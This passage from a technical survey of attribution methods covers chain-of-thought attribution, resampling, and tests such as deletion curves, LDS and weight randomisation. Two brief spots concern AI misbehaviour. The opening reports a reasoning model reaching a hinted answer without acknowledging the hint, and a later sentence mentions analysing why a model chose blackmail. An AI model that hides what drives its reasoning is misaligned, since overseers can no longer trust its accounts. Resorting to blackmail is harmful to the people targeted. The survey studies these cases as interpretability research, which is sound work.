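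Another experiment traced how a sentence in the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. The researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Removing the hint only after the reasoning is written would understate its influence, because the reasoning already reflects it.

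However, any trace that ends in B should make B more likely as the model reads more of it. Measuring how much of the rise is due to the hint would require comparing these traces with ones that reached B without a hint. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, which is some separate evidence that the hint changed the reasoning.

### Influence on the text actually written

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, return to a single, fixed transcript. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and asks how much each unit raised the probability of each later one. For a generated unit $y_t$ with $|y_t|$ tokens, it fits the linear model

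$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t\mid\text{earlier units}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

As in ContextCite, each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its unit is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weights ($\alpha$ for prompt units, $\beta$ for earlier generated units) are the scores.

By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time. Each run gives the probabilities of all later units, so the number of runs needed to score every pair is only proportional to the number of units. If the fit has no penalty on the weights, these scores are exactly leave-one-out scores, so they can miss the influence of a result that the model states more than once, as reasoning models often do. Also removing random pairs of units doubled the number of runs but improved the results only slightly.

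Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic problems. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the log-probability of the unit they were explaining fell. AttriCoT beat the attention-blocking method of Bogdan and colleagues in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the two were nearly equal in the other, Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles. On school maths problems, AttriCoT led the better version of that method by 3% to 19% and far outperformed asking a language model to rank the units. The test suits AttriCoT because both measure how removing units affects the log-probability of the written text, whereas the attention-blocking method measures changes in the whole predicted distribution.

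### One transcript or all the transcripts the model could have written

Macar and colleagues argue that a single transcript isn't enough to understand what caused a model's decision, because the model could have written many others from the same prompt. Wei and colleagues defend studying one transcript, arguing that users see a particular piece of reasoning and may want that exact text explained.

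The two approaches can rank the same sentences in opposite orders. Removing "24 eggs" from the egg problem makes the next written step, "24 − 3 = 21", less likely, so G1 gets a high score in the fixed transcript. With resampling, G1 scores close to zero because the model almost always reaches 42 anyway. The decision to convert 66666 to decimal could show the reverse. Once the transcript contains the decimal number, removing the sentence that proposed the conversion may hardly affect the probability of "19 bits". But if the model resampled from that point without the sentence, it would more often stay with 20.

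Both results are correct, but they apply to different questions. A fixed transcript is the right tool for checking which figures an invoice total came from. Finding out why a model chose blackmail, or what would have prevented it, requires resampling, because a fixed transcript always contains the same decision.

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study had 144 sentences, and resampling at every sentence takes 14,400 continuations. At about 2,100 tokens each, explaining a single trace would require generating some 30 million tokens. The researchers reduced this somewhat by ignoring sentences after the answer stopped changing.

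| Method | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Which prompt sentences does this output trace back to? | About 150 runs for 144 sentences, if the scores come from removals |
| Tokengeist | Which earlier turns does this claim trace back to? | At most one attribution per turn, if it never explains the same turn twice |
| AttriCoT | Which earlier units made each part of this text more likely? | About 150 runs for 144 sentences |
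| Thought Anchors | How would the answer change if the model wrote something else here? | Up to 14,400 continuations for 144 sentences |
| Thought Branches | How would the outcome change if this idea never appeared? | The same, plus more each time the idea returns |

The first three methods only run the model on existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. AttriCoT needs the model's token probabilities. Resampling doesn't, but it requires an interface that lets the model continue from the middle of its own reasoning.

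To study a model's general behaviour, it can be more efficient to spread the samples over many transcripts. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. This average doesn't show what decided any particular application.

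Resampling at only a few sentences limits the computation needed for a single long trace. AttriCoT's scores are a poor way to choose those sentences, because a sentence that changed the whole course of the reasoning can score low. It makes more sense to start with sentences that settle on a plan or revise earlier reasoning.

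## Checking whether an attribution is right

An attribution method scores every input whether or not the scores are right, and real data don't come with correct scores for comparison. If a map of the scores for a film review highlights "the", the map alone can't show whether the method failed or the model relies on that word. A sensible-looking map is also weak evidence, because people find a map sensible when it matches their own reading of the text, and the model may process the text differently.

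Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. Tests on small artificial tasks are a sensible first step because they can rule out a method before anyone applies it to real data.

### Tasks with a known answer

Linear models are useful for finding bugs in attribution code because their Shapley values follow directly from their weights. Zhao and colleagues ran a version of TempShap on linear forecasters for three real datasets and recovered these values exactly. The method they compared it with, which considers only groups of related readings, produced values that had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 with the correct ones. If a method that is meant to be exact gives the wrong sign on a linear model, or shifts every score by one time step, its code has a bug.

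Linear forecasters have no gates or hidden state, so the next test uses a recurrent network. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained 50 LSTMs to add two numbers and another 50 to subtract them. At each step the LSTM reads a vector with two entries, one of which is zero. Only numbers in the first entry count towards the answer, and each series contains exactly two of them. Each LSTM had a single hidden unit and was trained on series of 4 to 10 steps. The LSTMs solved series of 13 or 14 steps with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

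If a network outputs $n_a - n_b$, an attribution should assign $n_a$ to the first number, $-n_b$ to the second, and zero to every other step. These scores are clear only because the two numbers don't interact. If the network multiplied them instead, the right scores would depend on the definition of influence, as in the earlier worked example.

The table shows how much of the total relevance, ignoring signs, each method assigned to the two numbers that matter. Occlusion is leave-one-out with the removed input replaced by zeros.

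| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, signal takes all | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 99.68% | 98.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.92% | 49.4% |
| Relevance propagation, half | 54.09% | 42.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.82% | 25.4% |
| Relevance propagation, absolute | 18.01% | 15.1% |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 18.14% | 15.0% |

On subtraction, the last two rules did no better than giving every step the same score, which would put 14% or 15% of the relevance on the two correct steps. Contextual decomposition also got signs wrong. Its scores for the first number should have risen with that number, but the average correlation between them was −0.26.

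Addition is easier to explain because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. For subtraction, the network has to store which number came first, and Arras and colleagues point out that it uses its gates to do this. They suggest that contextual decomposition fails because it splits the gates into a sum, which becomes inaccurate when they are almost fully open or closed, as they are here. They attribute occlusion's failure to the removal of a number, since the network had always received two relevant numbers and its output is unreliable with only one.

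That can't be the full explanation for occlusion, because about 75% of its relevance went to the distractions, and setting a distraction to zero leaves both important numbers in place. But it also creates a step with two zeros, which never occurred in training either. The network's response to such a step is arbitrary, and occlusion counts that response as influence.

The results also varied between networks that had learned the same task equally well. For contextual decomposition on subtraction, the standard deviation across the 50 LSTMs was 26 percentage points, so testing a single network could have made the method look either acceptable or useless.

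Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. The network has only one hidden unit, so a method can't assign relevance to the wrong unit, and it runs for only 14 steps, so the test hardly checks whether scores remain accurate over long distances. Gradient times input passed the test, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that its scores don't add up to the output in a Mamba model. A method that fails on subtraction is a poor choice for an LSTM, but passing shows only that a method can handle a small network whose inputs don't interact.

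Researchers can check attributions for larger networks by planting the signal at a known time. Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM with 32 units on 24-step series in which one feature mattered only around step 9 and another only around step 17. They calculated the average position of each feature's scores. TempShap gave 9.4 and 16.4, while GroupSegment-SHAP, which scores groups of features over stretches of time, gave 13.0 and 11.5. If the steps are numbered from 0 to 23, a flat map has an average position of 11.5, so an average near the middle of the window can mean that the method found no location.

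All these tests assume that the model has learned the task, which the LSTM of Ismail and colleagues had hardly done for early signals.

### Deletion tests

On real data, one can test whether the inputs a method ranks highest matter to the model by removing the highest-ranked input, then the next one as well, and so on, and recording the probability of the predicted class each time. The plot of these probabilities, called a deletion curve, should fall quickly if the ranking is good. Suppose the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.40 and then 0.35 under one ranking, and from 0.95 to 0.93 and then 0.40 under another. The first ranking is better because its average probability is lower (0.57, compared with 0.76).

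Almost any model gets worse when it loses enough of its input, so the curve needs a comparison. One option is a random order. Another is the reverse of the method's own order, as in the test of MambaLRP. This comparison gives the degradation score:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k^{\text{lowest first}} - p_k^{\text{highest first}}\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the class after $k$ removals. A score near zero means the method's ranking is no more useful than its reverse, and a negative score means the reverse is better.

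Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,849 film-review sentences, using a bidirectional LSTM that chooses among five classes. They removed up to three words per sentence and measured the change in accuracy. For sentences the network had classified correctly, they removed the words that most supported the right class, which should lower accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they removed the words that most opposed the right class, which should raise it. They scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, scores 100.

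| Method | Supporting words removed | Opposing words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Relevance propagation, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in logit | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Relevance propagation, absolute | −1 | −1 |
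| Relevance propagation, half | −3 | 3 |

The squared gradient did worse than random removal in the second test because it is never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly matter, like "the", rather than to words that oppose the class.

Occlusion gets perfect scores because it does what the deletion test does, which is remove a word and measure the change in the prediction. If the two use the same replacement and measure the same output, no ranking can beat occlusion when only one word is removed. Arras and colleagues therefore use it as a reference for judging the other methods. The result for relevance propagation is more informative, because relevance is calculated without removing any words.

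Agreement between an attribution method and a test is weak evidence when both replace inputs in the same way, because they can share the same mistakes. The subtraction networks solve every ordinary series without using the distractions, yet occlusion gives the distractions high scores. A deletion test that sets them to zero would confirm those scores, because the zeros change the output. TempShap's advantage over leave-one-out also largely disappeared when the test used replacements that fitted the remaining readings. At least one replacement in the test should therefore differ from the method's own.

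Jang and colleagues raise a different objection to tests that measure accuracy. If a model relies on a misleading input, removing that input can make the model more accurate, so a method that correctly identified the input would score poorly. Measuring the change in the model's prediction avoids this problem and doesn't require the true labels.

### Inputs that cancel each other

Removing many inputs at once can also hide their effects. Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.6. Input A raises this probability by 0.3, B lowers it by 0.3, and C and D each raise it by 0.05. One method ranks A and B highest, and another ranks C and D highest. If the effects add, removing A and B together leaves the probability at 0.6, while removing C and D lowers it to 0.5. The test therefore favors the second method, even though A and B each have a larger effect than C or D.

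| Readings removed | Probability after each removal | Change from start to end | Total of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, then D | 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A test that compares only the start and the end prefers the method that chose C and D, although A and B matter six times as much. Jang and colleagues therefore add up the changes along the way. Their cumulative prediction difference is

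$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

where $F$ is the list of class probabilities and $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked readings, ordered by the absolute size of their scores. With two classes, the formula doubles the totals in the table, because both probabilities change. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, starts with the lowest-ranked readings instead, and its total should be small.

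This choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. When Jang and colleagues masked 20% of the intensive-care readings at once, ContraLSP changed the most predictions, leaving 92.1% the same, compared with 97.4% for integrated gradients. On the cumulative measure over 50 readings, ContraLSP came last of 14 methods with 0.013, compared with 0.342 for integrated gradients. Methods like ContraLSP tend to give no importance to readings that oppose the prediction, so when the readings they select are masked together, their effects don't cancel out.

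The cumulative measure has its own weakness, since its total can change with the order in which the same readings are removed. Suppose two readings each add 3 to a logit and two others each subtract 3, so the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Removing both positive readings first lowers the probability to 0.047 and then 0.002, and removing the negative ones brings it back to 0.5. The absolute changes add up to about 1.0. Alternating between positive and negative readings moves the probability between 0.5 and 0.047 four times, for a total of 1.8. For this reason, Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs to choose the order. They introduced the measure in the same paper as TIMING, the method that scores best on it, so a result on another group's measure would be stronger evidence.

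Inputs should sometimes be removed in order of their signed scores rather than their absolute size. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know which readings make a forecast more accurate, so they removed those with the highest positive scores first. Their deletion score is 1 if the forecast immediately becomes as bad as it is with every reading masked. For a linear forecaster on weather data, the signed ranking scored 1.95 and a ranking by absolute size scored 0.85. The score of 1.95 means that the forecast was worse with some readings masked than with all of them masked, because the signed ranking left the harmful readings in place until last.

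If some readings are said to support a prediction and others to oppose it, the clearest test is to remove each group separately. The prediction's probability should fall without the supporting readings and rise without the opposing ones.

### Results that depend on the class

An average score over all examples can hide the fact that an attribution method works for only one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, looked for differences between classes in eight artificial datasets. Each series had 150 steps of random noise with one pattern added, such as a pulse or a sine wave. The pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. They trained two kinds of convolutional network and explained their predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

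Each map received two scores. The location score measured how well the map's highest values matched the position of the pattern, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The degradation score measured the effect of deletion. The maps had better location scores for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but better degradation scores for class 0 in six of the eight. For one network, with sine waves of different strength, occlusion had a location score of 0.68 for class 1 and 0.31 for class 0. Its degradation scores, when zeros replaced the deleted values, were 0.23 for class 1 and 0.56 for class 0.

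The two measures also disagreed about individual series. Their correlation, calculated separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

Differences like these could come from how the model responds to missing data. Suppose a model classifies a blank heart recording as "healthy" with a probability of 0.95. Deleting readings from a healthy patient's recording, in any order, would then barely lower that probability, so even a perfect ranking of the readings would have a degradation score near zero. For a sick patient, deleting readings moves the prediction towards "healthy", and the order of deletion has a visible effect. Reporting the model's prediction for a fully masked series, along with separate results for each class, would reveal this problem.

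The location score assumes that a good map covers the whole pattern, but a network may need only part of it. Baer and colleagues suggest that attributions for a sudden shift in level concentrate on the points where the level changes. A map that marks only those points could describe the network correctly and still get a low score.

Jang and colleagues found a similar disagreement on artificial data in which the important feature switches over time. A method called Extrmask was better than TIMING at finding the planted readings, with a precision of 0.98 against 0.93 and a recall of 0.75 against 0.43, but TIMING's readings had the larger cumulative effect on the prediction (0.21 against 0.17). The two studies used different networks, and those of Baer and colleagues weren't recurrent. Still, both results are a reason to report location and deletion separately, because a method can be good at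 finding the pattern that generated the data without being good at finding what the model uses.

### Two tests for language models

For a language model, the usual deletion test measures the drop in the log-probability of a fixed response, as leave-one-out does, but removes the $k$ highest-ranked sentences together. This test checks only the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks all the scores together. It removes random sets of sentences and asks whether the scores predict which removals hurt most. If $s_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 when the sentence stays in the context, the predicted value for a removal is

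$$\hat g(v) = \sum_i s_i v_i$$

The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the model's actual results.

In the earlier example about a library's closing time, ContextCite gave the four sentences scores of 1, 5, 0 and 0. Suppose we keep only sentences 1 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 1, 2 and 3, then 3 alone. Adding the scores of the kept sentences gives predictions of 1, 5, 6 and 0. If the actual log-odds are −2, 2, 3 and −3, the predictions are in the right order and the LDS is 1. A method that wrongly gave the highest score to the sentence about the building's age, with scores of 0, 1, 5 and 0, would predict 0, 1, 6 and 5, and its LDS would be 0.4.

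LDS can also show when leave-one-out misses the influence of redundant inputs. For the email that states the meeting day twice, leave-one-out scores predict the same result for every removal, but removing both lines makes "Tuesday" much less likely.

Trinh and colleagues applied both tests to four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM searches long contexts using scores similar to leave-one-out, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar tokens. The table shows the results on TyDiQA, a set of questions with supporting texts.

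| Method | Drop after removing the top unit, Llama 3 8B | The same, Qwen3-8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 61.7 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 99.8 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 50.2 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 49.8 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Trinh and colleagues argue that each test favours methods that work the same way as the test. ContextCite fits a linear model to random removals, which is close to what LDS measures, and it had the highest LDS for all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Leave-one-out calculates the drop after one removal, and AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest drop in six of the nine. The three exceptions were all on Llama 3 8B. No method can produce a larger drop than exact leave-one-out if both use the same units and the same model as the test, so AttriBoT's approximation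 probably chose the wrong unit more often on that model.

To avoid this bias, Trinh and colleagues also measured accuracy on the cybersecurity questions described earlier. They combined how much accuracy the top-ranked passages recovered on their own with how much was lost when those passages were removed. On this measure TracLLM was best in seven of nine settings, though it had not come first on either test in the table for any model or dataset. The accuracy test used different questions, so part of the change could come from the data.

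A supporting passage may score near zero only because the model could already produce the fact without it. Neither removal test detects this, because removing the passage has as little effect in the test as in the attribution method.

### Randomising the weights

An attribution should change if the model does. Arras and colleagues credit Adebayo and colleagues with testing this in 2018 by randomising a model's weights and its training data. For a sequence model, the weight test could work as follows:

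1. Compute the maps for a few hundred inputs with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the maps again, explaining the same class.
3. Do the same for each layer below, until the whole model is random.
4. At every stage, calculate the rank correlation between the new maps and the original ones, using the absolute scores.

Absolute scores matter here because random weights can reverse the signs, and signed maps that highlight the same words could then look unrelated.

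If randomising a model's weights leaves its attribution maps nearly the same, the maps don't depend on what the model learned. An ordinary attention map fails this test because the model computes its attention weights before the output layer, so randomising that layer changes the predictions but not the map. Such a map may show which entries a layer used, but it can't explain why the model chose "positive" over "negative".

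Recurrent networks need particular care because their structure favours recent inputs even before training. With small random weights and no bias, a forget gate stays near 0.5, so a cell retains about 3% of an input after five steps. The untrained network's gradient map will therefore highlight the last few words of almost any text. If the trained network's map does the same, the preference for recent words may come from the architecture. Gradient times input has a similar problem with large values, because it multiplies the gradient by the input itself. A reading of 40 among readings near 1 will usually get a high score even from a random network.

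Some similarity is therefore normal and can even be correct. If a series is zero except for one spike, and the reference is all zeros, only the spike can change the output relative to the reference, whatever the weights are. The test is more useful on inputs where several parts could plausibly drive the prediction, such as a review with both positive and negative words.

The data version of the test requires training a second model on the same inputs with shuffled labels. This model can only memorise the labels, so it should not learn to treat "superb" as evidence of a positive review. If its maps still highlight "superb" as much as the original model's, the method is probably responding to the text and not to what the model learned from the labels. The test takes a full training run, so it is practical for a small LSTM but rarely for a large language model.

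Either version of the test can rule out a method, but passing proves little. A method that derived meaningless scores from the weights would pass easily, because its scores would change completely with every new set of weights.

### Judging someone else's attribution

People who read a report or a paper usually can't run these tests themselves, but they can check whether the evidence matches the claim.

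| Claim | Evidence it needs | Sign that the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on recurrent models | Correct scores on a task where order matters, for several trained networks | Tests only on tasks like addition, or no figure for how well the networks solved them |
| These inputs drove the prediction | A deletion curve that falls faster than with random removal | A few highlighted examples and no comparison |
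| The prediction would change without this input | A new run without it, using at least two kinds of replacement | Only gradients or attention weights, or zeros as the only replacement |
| This input had no influence | Removal together with other inputs that contain the same information | Only one-at-a-time removals |
| These readings supported the prediction and those opposed it | Separate removal of each group, with opposite effects | One test that removes both groups together |
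| The scores are shares of the output | The sum of the scores compared with the output on many examples | Scores rescaled to add up to 100% |
| The scores predict what happens when parts of the context are missing | A high LDS on removals that the method didn't use for fitting | Only the effect of removing the top sentence |
| The map shows what this model learned | Clearly different maps after randomising the weights | No comparison with an untrained model |
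| This method is better than the others | Results for each class, and at least one test that differs from the method's own calculation | A single average on a test that removes inputs in the same way as the method |
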